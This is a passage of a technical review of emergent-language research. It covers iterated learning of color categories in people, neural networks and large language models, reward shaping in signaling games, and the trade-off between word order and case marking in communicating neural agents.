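The debate started with an experiment by Xu and colleagues, who ran 30 chains of 13 people each. Participants saw example colors labeled with invented words, then labeled all 330 chips of the World Color Survey. The maximum number of words in a language ranged from two to six, and each participant saw six examples per word, or 12 to 36 chips. The examples stayed on the screen, so participants had less to remember.

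Twenty chains started from random labels, and the other ten from blocks of hue or lightness. The random chains quickly became more regular and more similar to the survey's languages. From the fourth generation onward, a statistical test did not detect a greater difference between these chains and the languages than among the languages themselves.

Any regular division of the colors might have reduced the difference from the survey, so Xu and colleagues shifted the final systems along the hue dimension. The shifted systems were just as regular but matched the survey less well. To check whether participants were only reproducing English, the researchers had nine other people label the chips with six English color words. These nine agreed with one another more than with the chains. But all the participants spoke English, so the experiment could not fully separate general human biases from the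 influence of English.

*Language evolution in the lab tends toward informative communication*, by Carstensen, Xu and colleagues (2015), reported that chains of learners produce increasingly informative categories for colors and spatial relations. The color result came from a reanalysis of the 2013 data. The learners did not communicate with each other, so Carstensen and colleagues suggested that people might be biased toward learning informative languages.

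Carr, Smith and colleagues disagreed in *Simplicity and informativeness in semantic category systems* (2020). They built two kinds of Bayesian learners that sample a language from the posterior. In the first kind, a language's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to describe its categories, while in the second it halves with every extra bit of communicative cost, the average information a listener still lacks after hearing a word.

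The items formed an eight-by-eight grid, and each language could have at most four words. Chains of learners biased toward simplicity lost words and ended up with striped categories that depended on only one dimension of the grid. Learners with a strong informativeness bias kept all four words and divided the grid into quadrants. With a weak informativeness bias, the languages did not improve, because that prior mainly favors having more words and four was already the maximum.

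Then 224 people replaced the simulated learners in 12 chains. They learned words for circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, and saw 32 of the 64 circles during training. Two chains ended with one word, one with two, eight with three, and one with all four. Of the ten chains that kept more than one word, eight divided the circles by angle and two by size. No chain settled on quadrants, and communicative cost did not fall over the first ten generations. The simplicity model also fit the participants' answers much better than the informativeness model.

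Carr and colleagues explain the earlier results as a by-product of simplicity. A simple language groups neighboring items together, which also makes it more informative, but losing words makes it less informative. In the color experiment, they argue, participants had to use a fixed number of words and so couldn't lose any, although Xu and colleagues describe that number as a maximum. In the experiment on spatial relations, participants saw words for every item, so words disappeared very slowly.

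They tested this explanation by giving their simplicity learners all the items. Communicative cost fell from 5 bits to about 4.7 over ten generations, much like the drop from 5.8 to 5.5 in the experiment with people. Over 100 generations, this improvement gradually disappeared as the learners lost words. Ten generations of human learners may therefore be too few to show a chain's long-run outcome.

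Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, measuring the IB efficiency of both sets of human chains. Simon Kirby, who had also worked on the circle experiment, was a coauthor. In both sets, the languages moved toward the theoretical limit, and most ended between the simplest and the most informative system their words allowed. In all but two chains of each set, the final language was more efficient than all 1,000 shuffled versions of it.

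Imel and colleagues suggest that people may have a flexible bias toward informativeness even when they do not need to communicate, but acknowledge that the experimental design could have produced the result. The shuffled versions are a weak comparison because shuffling scatters each word over unrelated items. A learner who cares only about simplicity would also group neighboring items and so do better than the shuffled versions. For the circles, Imel and colleagues also had to estimate from the chains themselves how much attention people paid to angle and size.

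Carlsson and colleagues' results partly fit both accounts. Learning alone made the networks' languages efficient, as Carstensen and colleagues would expect, but often too simple, as Carr and colleagues predicted. The networks had no explicit preference for informative languages, so the results are compatible with the by-product explanation.

Carr and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Silvey, Kirby and Smith that tested people on all the versions of the procedure: individual categorization, communication games, iterated learning, and iterated learning with communication. Communication alone was not the best way to create categories that work well for communication. Repeated learning produced compact categories, which were useful to a listener as a side effect. In Carlsson and colleagues' experiment, the graded color reward gave the networks a second source of compactness, so the experiment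 cannot separate the effect of learning on compactness from that of the game.

### Language models in the learner's place

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, also tested large language models as learners. They first had 39 models name the survey's chips in English. The models' naming systems varied widely, and many were simpler than those of English speakers. Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came closest to English.

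The researchers then recreated the chains of Xu and colleagues with four large models. Each generation was a new prompt with six examples of each invented word, each paired with three numbers. The numbers encoded a color but were described in the prompt only as "features". The model then labeled all 330 chips, and a sample of its answers went into the next prompt. It learned only from the examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

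All four models started from random labels and moved close to the efficiency limit within about four generations, as fast as the human chains. Gemini covered the same range of complexity as human languages. Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up with simpler systems, much like Carlsson and colleagues' networks that played no game. With 14 words and 84 examples, most of the models moved to simple systems immediately. Imel and Zaslavsky suspect that the models differ in how well they learn from long lists of examples. Smaller models often failed to produce any useful categories.

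Gemini's languages were even more efficient than those of the human chains, and more similar to the survey's languages. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) similarly reports that categories extracted from language models, without any transmission, were more efficient than human categories, balancing compression against loss of meaning better.

Language models are a less clean test of learning biases than small networks with random weights, because they were trained on vast amounts of human text, including text about colors. Disguising the task reduces this problem but may not remove it. When the researchers presented the chips for English naming in CIELAB coordinates instead of the red, green and blue values common online, even the best models did poorly. Their ability to judge which colors are similar therefore seems to depend on a familiar format.

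Imel and Zaslavsky also tested Gemini on the circles from Carr and colleagues' experiment, showing them as images because the model had trouble with pairs of numbers. The categories again became more compact over the generations, but they distinguished both size and angle, whereas the human chains had almost always settled on one of the two. The test was small, with only four words and four chains shown in the paper, but it suggests that a model can develop orderly categories without sharing people's preferences about which distinctions to keep.

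## How shaping the reward changes the language

Carlsson and colleagues' listener received a partial reward for choosing a color close to the correct one, and this graded reward favored names for compact groups of colors. This is an example of reward shaping, which means adding to or grading a task's reward so that agents learn the task more easily. The base reward is the reward for accomplishing the task itself. In Lewis's signaling game, it is 1 for the right choice and 0 for any other.

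Experimenters shape rewards because untrained agents rarely succeed. A speaker trained with REINFORCE learns nothing from a round that earns 0, so in a hard task it may go thousands of rounds without guidance. A bonus for partial progress solves that problem, but it can also affect which language the agents develop.

### What the shaping theorem guarantees

A carelessly designed bonus can lead an agent away from the intended task. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe an agent trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It earned a bonus for riding toward the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles.

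Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the condition that rules out such failures. Their setting is an agent that moves through a series of states and tries to maximize its total reward, where a reward t steps in the future counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays a bonus for moving from s to s′ of

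F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential is higher near the goal, approaching it earns a bonus and retreating costs one. Over a whole episode, the potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. If the final state has a potential of 0, all that remains is

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀).

The total bonus depends only on the starting state s₀, so it changes the return from every course of action by the same amount. The same courses of action are therefore optimal with or without the bonus.

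The condition is also necessary, because every bonus of another form leads an agent, in at least one task, to a policy that is not optimal under the base reward. Other changes may still be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies.

### Why the guarantee does not protect a language

The theorem guarantees that the set of optimal policies stays the same, and a signaling game has many optimal policies. In the miniature world of four objects and four messages, agents can win every round with any of the 24 unambiguous languages. Potential-based shaping leaves all 24 optimal, but it does not determine whether agents learn one of the 8 compositional languages or one of the 16 holistic ones. That difference does not affect success at the task, but it is the result that matters to someone studying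 the language.

Some reinforcement learners keep an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state, and shaping can influence that choice by changing where they start. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner, given potential-based bonuses, makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potential already added to its estimates. When several solutions are equally good, the starting point can decide which one a learner reaches, as it did in Skyrms's games with three states.

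The proof does not cover REINFORCE. In a one-round signaling game, the speaker and listener start with an object and receive one shared reward at the end, so a potential-based bonus adds up to −Φ(object) whatever message the speaker sends, and it cannot favor one message over another. Any shaped reward that affects the choice of message, including the graded color reward, therefore falls outside the theorem and can change which languages are best as well as which ones agents find.

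Networks that earn similar rewards can develop different languages. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) describes networks with built-in tendencies to attend to color, size or shape. Their average test rewards were between 0.914 and 0.968 in all conditions, compared with 0.33 for guessing. But their messages mostly described whichever attribute the networks were biased toward, and the speaker's bias mattered more than the listener's.

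### A game of giving directions

In *Shaped Rewards Bias Emergent Language* (2021), Boldt and colleagues tested how shaping affects a language, using a navigation game in which a speaker guides a listener to a goal. They found that a shaped reward biases what the messages mean, changes their entropy, and can mask the effects of other variables an experimenter wants to study.

Boldt and Mortensen (2022), in *Modeling Emergent Lexicon Formation with a Self-Reinforcing Stochastic Process*, give exact rules for a similar game. The listener starts at a random point in a circle 9 units wide and has 27 steps to reach a goal region with a radius of 1 unit at the center. Only the speaker knows where the listener is. Before each step, it sends one of 64 words, and the listener moves up to 1 unit on the basis of that word alone. The base reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The shaped reward, paid at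 every step, is

|s| · cos θ,

where |s| is the length of the step and θ is the angle between the step and the direction of the goal. A full step straight toward the goal earns 1, a full step directly away earns −1, and a sideways step earns 0.

Shaping can influence meaning because the shaped reward grades every word by how accurately it points at the goal. Under the base reward alone, any set of words that brings the listener to the goal succeeds, and a detour only takes extra time. Suppose the speaker has words for evenly spaced directions and always uses the closest one. Under the shaped reward, a full step then earns an average of 0.83 with three words, 0.90 with four and 0.97 with eight. By choosing this reward, the designer has already decided that words should stand for compass directions and that finer directions are better.

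Shaping may also mask the effects of other variables. The size of the goal region affects how easily a listener earns the base reward, so it could affect the language. But the shaping reward for each step does not depend on that size, so if this reward dominates training, varying the size may change the language little.

Boldt and Mortensen describe the shaped reward as the decrease in distance to the goal, but their formula also rewards some steps that bring the listener no closer. A listener 1.5 units from the center can circle it in steps of 1 unit, and each step earns 1/3 because it points slightly inward. With their discount factor of 0.9, 27 such steps are worth 3.1, while stepping straight into the goal earns 2, counting both rewards. The formula can therefore reproduce the bicycle problem, although Boldt and Mortensen report no such circling. A reward for the true decrease in distance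 would be zero for these steps.

### Entropy without a change of reward

The entropy of the words is 6 bits, its maximum, when the speaker uses all 64 equally often, and 2 bits when it uses only four equally often. Entropy also depends on things other than shaping. Boldt and Mortensen kept the rewards fixed, varied four training settings, and measured how consistently entropy rose or fell with each. They also built FiLex, a model with no listener, goal or reward. It starts with equal weights for all words, draws some in proportion to their weights, and increases the weights of those it drew, so words that happen to be drawn early are drawn more often later.

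The table gives rank correlations with entropy, which run from −1 to 1.

| Setting that increases | Agents in the game | FiLex |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | −0.86 | −0.87 |
| Steps collected before each update | +0.84 | +0.95 |
| Length of training | −0.61 | −0.53 |
| Number of available words | +0.65 | +0.77 |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. In FiLex, its counterpart is the size of an update relative to the total starting weight. If 64 words share a starting weight of 10 and the first update adds 1 to a single word, that word's probability rises from under 2 percent to about 11 percent. If the words share a starting weight of only 0.1, its probability rises to 91 percent, and the vocabulary has almost collapsed to one word after a single draw.

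A follow-up, *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language* (2022), added a fifth setting and three more environments. The model predicted the direction of the effect in all 20 combinations. In one of these environments, every round gives a reward of 1 whatever the agents do, so differences in entropy there cannot come from the reward.

Agents also tend to send no more information than the task requires. In one game from *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019), the speaker sees a binary number and the listener already knows some of its digits. The speaker could have sent the whole number, but the entropy of its messages fell toward the minimum, the number of digits the listener lacked. To show that a shaped reward lowers entropy, a researcher therefore needs to compare it with an unshaped reward on the same task with the same training settings.

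### Color names from success alone

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, by Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), the speaker saw one of the 330 color chips of the World Color Survey and sent one of 1,024 words, enough to name every chip separately. The listener had to pick that chip out of two. The only training signal was whether the listener chose correctly, with no explicit reward shaping and no successive generations of learners.

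The experimenters varied how similar the two chips could be. The resulting naming systems were nearly as efficient as possible, and their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, close to the range of human languages. The systems were somewhat more complex when the chips were harder to tell apart.

The reward did not favor simplicity. Chaabouni and colleagues grouped the colors with a standard clustering method to find how complex a system had to be to win every round. In the hardest version of the game, a perfect score required 5.39 bits of complexity, but the best pair of networks won 95 percent of rounds with 2.50 bits. In the easiest version, a perfect score required 3.12 bits, and the networks won 99 percent of rounds with 2.24 bits.

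Chaabouni and colleagues attributed this simplicity to the use of discrete symbols. In some training runs, they let the speaker send a blend of several symbols, which makes learning easier because the listener's error can pass directly back to the speaker's weights. Smoother blends led to more complex systems, and the smoothest also led to clearly less efficient ones. Networks trained with REINFORCE, in which the speaker always sends a single symbol, developed the simplest systems, even though their objective included the usual bonus for spreading probability over many words.

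This result depends on counting only pairs that won at least 95 percent of rounds, which left 60 of the 140 runs in the main experiment. The low complexity may also be specific to this game. Carlsson and colleagues' pairs without generations often exceeded the human range of complexity when the listener had to choose among all 330 chips for a graded reward. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, also reached near-optimal efficiency with a listener that had to reconstruct the color, but the amount of channel noise influenced complexity in that game. The games differ in reward, vocabulary and networks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

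Chaabouni and colleagues found that the neural agents' systems differed partly from human ones but shared features such as convex categories. An efficient system can still differ from human ones, as Carlsson and colleagues showed with random systems.

### A penalty for complexity

Tucker, Levy and colleagues, in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, took the opposite approach in 2022 and put simplicity into the training objective. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, give the fullest account. The agents maximize

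λ_U · E[U] − λ_I · E[D(m, m̂)] − λ_C · I(m; w).

U is success in the task, and D measures how far the listener's reconstruction m̂ is from the speaker's meaning m. I(m; w) is complexity in bits, as in the Information Bottleneck. The experimenter chooses the three weights λ.

Different terms in the reward can favor different meanings for the same words. In Tucker and colleagues' example, a passenger has two words for telling an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. If the reward depends only on safe driving, the best words mean "straight" and "veering", however narrow the safe range is. If it depends only on the accuracy of the driver's picture, the best words divide the circle of angles in half, even if that puts safe and unsafe angles in the same half.

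Tucker and colleagues trained agents on a color game in which a speaker named a slightly blurred color and a listener chose between two colors. They started with a small penalty on complexity and increased it step by step. The naming systems became simpler, passing through the whole range of complexity found in human systems while staying close to the theoretical limit. At the simple end, the agents used five words, and their system resembled that of Ifugao, a language of the Philippines.

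The researchers matched each language in the World Color Survey with the most similar artificial system. The average distance between them (gNID, where lower means more similar) was 0.151, compared with 0.42 and 0.38 for two kinds of networks trained only for task success. Systems computed to be optimally efficient, without any task, scored 0.18. A conventional network that sends arbitrary symbols did about as well as the new design when trained with the same objective, so the objective probably accounts for most of the improvement.

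Tucker and colleagues' gNID of 0.151 is not comparable with the average of 0.25 in Carlsson and colleagues' experiment. Carlsson and colleagues matched each artificial system to the closest human language, so every system unlike any human language raised their average. Tucker and colleagues matched each human language to the closest of a long series of artificial systems, so an unusual system did not affect the score if a better match existed.

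The systems' closeness to the theoretical limit is also unsurprising, because the objective contains the terms that define efficiency. Tucker and colleagues added a small penalty on the entropy of the words because it made the systems more human-like at a given complexity. They showed that these pressures are enough to produce human-like color names, but not whether such pressures would arise unprompted.

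Experimenters often limit complexity without such a term. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022), an earlier version of this work, notes that making messages discrete, adding noise or passing messages through a central processor all have that effect. An explicit weight at least makes the choice visible. But as *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) points out, it also fixes the language's level of detail at training time, so the agents cannot make finer distinctions when a new situation requires them.

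### Rewarding networks that already know English

In both of these color games, the networks invented color names from scratch. The networks in *NeLLCom-Lex* already knew English color words before the game began, which makes it easier to see what the reward changes. Zhang and colleagues kept this procedure and investigated why the game had left so many categories non-convex.

The English data come from a game between people and include 15,434 rounds in which one word was enough. Some words are far more common than others, and the most common has 2,585 examples. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the networks either learned the rare words poorly or developed private conventions with a single partner. They tested the first idea by duplicating examples of rare words during supervised learning until each word had at least 100 or 200. They tested the second by varying the number of listeners.

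The table gives averages over ten runs. The convexity score weights every word equally, however few colors it covers. Drift is the average distance in CIELAB space between the center of the colors the speaker uses a word for and the center of the colors people use it for.

| Training | Rounds won | Words used | Convexity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English data only | 0.87 | 13.6 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
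| Then game, 1 listener | 0.94 | 31.8 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| Same, rare words to 200 | 0.94 | 42.6 | 0.20 | 27.1 |
| Then game, 30 listeners | 0.92 | 21.7 | 0.31 | 49.2 |
| Same, rare words to 100 | 0.92 | 29.7 | 0.37 | 37.7 |
| Same, rare words to 200 | 0.93 | 37.2 | 0.26 | 27.7 |
| English speakers | 1.00 | 49.0 | 0.32 | – |

The game made the speakers better at communicating, but their words moved almost four times as far from human usage. People use a more specific word when the other chips look similar to the target, and networks trained only on the English data did this about as much as people do. The game halved this effect of context on the speakers' choice of words.

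With one listener, extra practice on rare words did not make the categories more convex, so poor learning of rare words cannot be the main cause of low convexity. The extra practice did enlarge the vocabulary and reduce the drift. Adding listeners made the categories more convex, which fits the idea that private conventions form between a speaker and a single listener. But the total amount of training stayed the same, so a speaker with 30 listeners made only one pass through the training data with each. Some of the effect may therefore come from training less with each listener.

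Zhang and colleagues prefer many listeners and moderate practice, but that preference depends on how much weight convexity is given. One listener with heavy practice produced the vocabulary size, specificity and word meanings closest to those of English speakers, but the least convex categories. English words were themselves far from perfectly convex in this data, with a score of 0.32, partly because the measure gives a rare word as much weight as "green".

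### What to report before calling a language emergent

Boldt and Mortensen (2022) note in *Recommendations for Systematic Research on Emergent Language* that there is no rigorous definition of what makes a language truly emergent rather than constrained or planned in advance. Without one, readers need to know what the experimenter supplied to judge a claim that a language is emergent.

A complete report of an experiment with a shaped reward includes the base reward, every added term and its weight, and the result of training with the base reward alone. If agents cannot learn the task without shaping, the experimenter can compare several shaped rewards and report which features of the language persist across them. The training settings matter as much, since the learning rate alone can determine how many words survive. The number of failed runs and the rule for excluding them are also as important.

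High task success does not make up for missing details. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues warn in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that agents can solve a task almost perfectly with messages that make little sense to people.

Experimenters also need to disclose whether they chose their settings for similarity to human language. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) openly searched for the training settings that made the agents' languages best at preparing a network to learn human ones. Because they were selecting for resemblance to human language, that resemblance is not evidence that such languages arise on their own.

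## Word order and case marking in chains of networks

Linguists have documented a common trade-off between word order and case marking in human languages. Chains of neural networks at first failed to reproduce it.

### Two ways to show who reads the book

In the English sentence "Mary reads the book", the word order shows who is reading. Japanese instead uses case marking, which means adding a particle or ending to a noun to show its role. Speakers add *ga* to the subject, Mary, and *o* to the object, the book, and can then put either one first. Lian (2025) uses this example in *Emergence of Linguistic Universals in Neural Agents* to explain why word order and case marking are largely redundant.

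Languages with flexible word order, such as Russian and Japanese, tend to have case marking, while languages with fixed order, such as English and Chinese, tend to have little or none. Koplenig, Meyer and colleagues (2017), in *The statistical trade-off between word order and word structure*, found a similar trade-off in Bible translations from almost 1,200 languages. *Cross-Linguistic Trade-Offs and Causal Relationships Between Cues to Grammatical Subject and Object* compares several of these cues in texts from 30 languages and reports that the strongest correlation by far is an inverse one between case marking and rigid order. It also cautions that speakers can drop case markers to save effort only after other changes, such as a more rigid order, have made the markers less useful.

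Correlations between languages do not establish causes, and many languages are related or have influenced one another. Fedzechkina, Newport and Jaeger (2016), in *Balancing Effort and Information Transmission During Language Acquisition*, therefore taught people miniature languages with six nouns, four verbs and one marker, "kah", which followed 67 percent of the objects. In the fixed-order language, every sentence ran subject, object, verb (SOV). In the flexible-order language, half the sentences put the object first (OSV). Twenty English speakers learned each language over three days and then described new videos, such as one of a chef hugging a referee.

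On the last day, learners of the fixed-order language marked 41 percent of objects, and eight of them never used the marker. Learners of the flexible-order language marked 71 percent. They kept using both orders about equally often on average, but marked 85 percent of objects in OSV sentences and 55 percent in SOV sentences.

This uneven marking makes the language clearer at no extra cost. In these languages, a listener who knows how the speaker talks has an average uncertainty about who did what of

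H = u · [−s · log₂ s − (1 − s) · log₂(1 − s)],

where u is the share of sentences without a marker and s is the share of those sentences that put the subject first. In the original flexible-order language, a third of the sentences lack a marker and could mean either thing, so H is 0.33 bits. A speaker who matched the learners' averages would leave 30 percent of sentences unmarked, three quarters of them SOV, and H would be 0.24 bits. Marking every OSV sentence and no SOV sentence would bring H to zero with only half the objects marked.

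In *Production efficiency can cause grammatical change*, Fedzechkina and Jaeger (2020) then tested whether people drop markers to save effort. Participants learned the same two grammars and built sentences by clicking on words. The researchers varied how many extra clicks a marked object required, with 20 people in each of the six conditions.

| Extra clicks for a marker | Objects marked, fixed order | Objects marked, flexible order |
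|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% |
| One | 43% | 64% |
| Two | 45% | 63% |

The trade-off between fixed word order and case marking appeared only when markers took extra clicks, which led learners of the fixed-order language to drop them. All the participants spoke English, but that cannot explain why these learners dropped markers only in that condition. The trade-off also arose without a communication partner, since no one had to understand the sentences.

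### Chains that kept their markers

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Word-order biases in deep-agent emergent communication*, looked for the same trade-off in iterated learning with LSTM networks. Their agents described paths on a grid. A path has up to five segments, each one to three steps in a single direction, which allows 88,572 paths. The researchers wrote the starting languages by hand. For a path of two steps left, one right and three up, some of the sentences are

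- fixed order without markers: left 2 right 1 up 3
- fixed order with markers: first left 2 second right 1 third up 3
- free order with markers: third up 3 first left 2 second right 1.

The markers here serve the same purpose as case markers, although they show when a segment happens rather than who does what. They are redundant in the fixed-order language with markers, but a listener needs them to reconstruct the path in the free-order language.

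Each agent learned to describe paths and to follow descriptions. The first agent learned from the handwritten language, and each later agent learned from sentences the previous agent produced. The chains ran for ten generations. The number of markers stayed constant, although Chaabouni and colleagues had expected the redundant markers to fade.

In the free-order language, a five-segment path allows 120 phrase orders, but no agent in the last generation used more than ten of them. Which orders survived depended on the random starting weights. If some orders happened to become more common in one generation, the next generation learned from that skewed sample. The languages remained almost perfectly intelligible.

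Single agents had shown a hint of the trade-off. As speakers, they learned a free-order language faster with markers, but when a fixed order followed the path's sequence, they learned the language faster without them. This small bias did not grow over the generations, although the Bayesian chains showed that repeated learning can magnify a slight bias. The training procedure probably explains the difference. New agents trained on 80 percent of the paths until their accuracy stopped improving, so there was hardly any transmission bottleneck and slower learning had little effect on the language. A tighter bottleneck might not have removed the markers either, because stopping training early filters out irregular messages, and a marker that always precedes the same phrase is regular.

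Chaabouni and colleagues offered another explanation. People tend to convey a message with as little work as possible (a least-effort bias), while a network is not penalized for longer sentences. The researchers suggested building some notion of effort into the networks.

### Adding effort, variation and a bottleneck

Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2021), in *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability*, tried this suggestion in the same path-description chains, along with two other changes. To imitate least effort, they had each trained speaker produce three, five or eight sentences for a path and passed on only the shortest. These chains started from the redundant language.

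The agents shortened their sentences by leaving out whole phrases instead of markers. These descriptions omitted segments of the path, which made them useless. New speakers copied the shortened sentences accurately, so speaking accuracy stayed high while listeners increasingly failed to recover the path.

The second change was to the starting language. Learners of a language that always uses markers never hear unmarked sentences, whereas the human learners had heard both kinds. Lian and colleagues therefore started with an equal mixture of the three languages. Without any pressure for short sentences, the agents roughly preserved this mixture for 20 generations. Psychologists call this copying of proportions probability matching.

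Only the mixture combined with the pressure for short sentences showed any sign of success. Within two generations, almost all sentences had a fixed order and no markers, and listeners still understood them. But after about five generations, the language began to collapse.

A simple calculation explains both the success and the collapse. Suppose each generation copies the proportions it hears, and speakers pass on the shortest of three sentences. A third of the first sentences have no markers, so the share without markers rises to 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70 after one generation and 1 − 0.30³ = 0.97 after two. Once all correct sentences are equally short, the same selection favors sentences that wrongly omit a phrase. If 1 percent of sentences do so, the share grows to 3, 9, 24 and 56 percent over the next four generations.

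Lian and colleagues also tried a less predictable mixture, in which each marker disappeared with a probability of 10 percent. This language became unintelligible before the agents could make it regular. When they withheld half of the data from each new generation, the mixture of sentence types changed very little. Such a bottleneck favors compositional languages over holistic ones, but all three languages in the mixture were already compositional, and half of the data was enough to learn every word and rule.

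Lian and colleagues averaged their accuracies over only three runs and showed the mixture of sentence types for just one. They concluded that a speaker's training should balance effort against the listener's chance of understanding.

### A reward for being understood

Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2023), in *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents*, include the listener in training. In their framework, NeLLCom, a speaker and a listener first learn a miniature language by supervised learning, then use it to play a signaling game. The color game NeLLCom-Lex is a later version of the framework.

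The networks learned languages copied from the 2016 human experiment. Sentences describe events such as Tom chasing Jerry, and two thirds of them mark the object with "mk". Both the fixed-order and flexible-order languages allow "Tom Jerry mk chase", but only the flexible-order one allows "Jerry mk Tom chase". Ten characters and eight actions give 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible events, and the networks trained on two thirds of them. The speaker received the three parts of each event in no particular order, so the input did not suggest a word order, whereas the sequence of steps in a path may have done so.

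The listener's task was to reconstruct the whole event. Both networks learned from the reward

r = log p(subject) + log p(object) + log p(action),

where each p is the probability that the listener gave to the correct answer. Suppose an unmarked sentence leaves the listener evenly divided about who chases whom. The reward is then log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −1.39, compared with 0 for complete certainty. Sentence length does not enter the formula.

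After supervised learning alone, the speakers reproduced the original proportions of orders and markers. Listeners understood almost all sentences of the fixed-order language but only 38.7 percent of new ones in the flexible-order language. Lian and colleagues attribute the low score to ambiguity, although a listener that understood every marked sentence would have scored about 67 percent.

The game changed both languages. In the fixed-order language, the speakers steadily dropped markers, and 17 of the 20 pairs ended with shorter sentences, compared with 14 of the 20 human learners. In the flexible-order language, OSV became twice as common as SOV, and the share of marked objects fell to about 55 percent. The listeners now understood 61.5 percent of the speakers' sentences about new events.

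Like the human learners, the neural speakers used case markers more often in OSV sentences. But they mostly reduced ambiguity by making one order dominant, whereas people kept both orders. Most pairs stopped communicating successfully in the last stage of training, which Lian and colleagues attribute to the instability of REINFORCE, so these results describe the networks when they communicated best.

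### How efficient the pairs became

Lian and colleagues measured effort as the average number of words per sentence and compared it with the uncertainty H. The table shows three of the pairs that started from the flexible-order language.

| Language | Words per sentence | Uncertainty (bits) | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting language | 3.67 | 0.33 | Both orders, two thirds marked |
| Pair 1 | 3.91 | 0.08 | OSV, nearly always marked |
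| Pair 19 | 3.19 | 0.77 | Both orders, few markers |
| Pair 20 | 3.39 | 0.09 | Mostly SOV, markers mainly on OSV |

Across the 20 pairs, shorter sentences went with greater uncertainty, and the relationship was nearly linear. Lian and colleagues regard this as a strong match to the human results, but much of this relationship follows from arithmetic. A sentence has three words plus an optional marker, so a speaker who leaves a share u of sentences unmarked uses 4 − u words on average. Uncertainty (H) can never exceed u. If the speaker uses both orders equally and marks them equally often, H equals u, and the pair lies exactly on a straight line. For the same reason, no pair could increase both effort (sentence length) and uncertainty from this starting point.

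A pair becomes more efficient only by moving below the line. Pair 20 was the only network pair that clearly did so, while several of the human learners did. The better evidence for the trade-off is therefore that the speakers dropped markers more often when word order was fixed.

### Effort and communication

The 2023 experiment isolates the effect of the reward fairly well. The same networks preserved the proportions of the language while they only copied it, and changed them once they were rewarded for being understood. They had no built-in preference for short sentences. The 2021 chains had such a preference but no listener, and they lost the language.

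It is less clear why the networks dropped markers instead of always using them. Lian and colleagues suggest that the networks make a language more systematic wherever that does no harm, but always marking the object would be just as systematic. The networks may have dropped markers because each additional word gives the speaker another chance to make a mistake, which would favor shorter sentences.

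The networks therefore reached a similar result to the human learners, but they needed a partner and no explicit penalty for using the marker. People reached it without a partner, but only when using the marker was penalized. People in a laboratory also have years of experience in making themselves understood, which a newly initialized network lacks.

The 2023 network pairs were never replaced by new learners, so they do not show what transmission would add. The human pairs of 2015 who were never replaced had nothing to gain by changing their language, but the networks that started with the ambiguous flexible-order language had something to gain by changing theirs.

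### Larger groups

Agents in the first version of NeLLCom could either speak or listen, but not both. *NeLLCom-X* (Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza, 2024) gave every agent both abilities, with shared representations of words and meanings, and had agents talk to themselves at regular intervals. Without this self-talk, some pairs communicated well even though one agent used mostly SOV order and the other mostly OSV, and neither could understand its own sentences.

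The researchers then started groups of 2, 4, 8 and 20 agents with a language in which both word orders were equally common and half the objects were marked. Each agent had about 200 turns of interaction, whatever the group size. For each group, the researchers measured how varied the word order was and how often the agents used markers. A positive correlation between the two indicates a trade-off, because it means that groups with more varied word order tended to use more markers. The correlation rose from 0.32 in pairs to 0.73 in groups of 20, and training pairs for longer did not raise theirs.

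This correlation does not follow from the definitions, so it is stronger evidence than the line relating effort to uncertainty. But the figure for the largest groups comes from only ten groups, compared with 100 pairs. Lian and colleagues left adding new generations to future work, although they expect transmission to strengthen even small biases.

### Other grammatical patterns

Many languages mark only some objects, a pattern called differential case marking. Spanish speakers say "Pepe ve la película" for "Pepe sees the film" but "Pepe ve a la actriz" for "Pepe sees the actress", adding "a" because a person is more likely than a film to be the one who sees. An experiment in 2012 suggested that people develop this pattern while learning a language. In a larger one in 2020, with more than 300 participants, it emerged reliably only when participants used the language with a simulated partner.

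Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2025), in *Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents*, also found that learning alone did not lead to differential marking in networks, but communication did. They used 20 characters and objects, half of which could appear in either role and half in only one. The networks had no notion of living things, so they could learn which roles were typical only from how often each character or object appeared in each role.

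The networks also broke the rules of the grammar more often after the game, in 21 to 25 percent of their sentences compared with about 10 percent before. Lian and colleagues excluded these sentences from the analysis of markers and word order. In preliminary runs that started with half the objects marked, the networks tended to drop the markers altogether, so the main experiments started with at least 60 percent marked.

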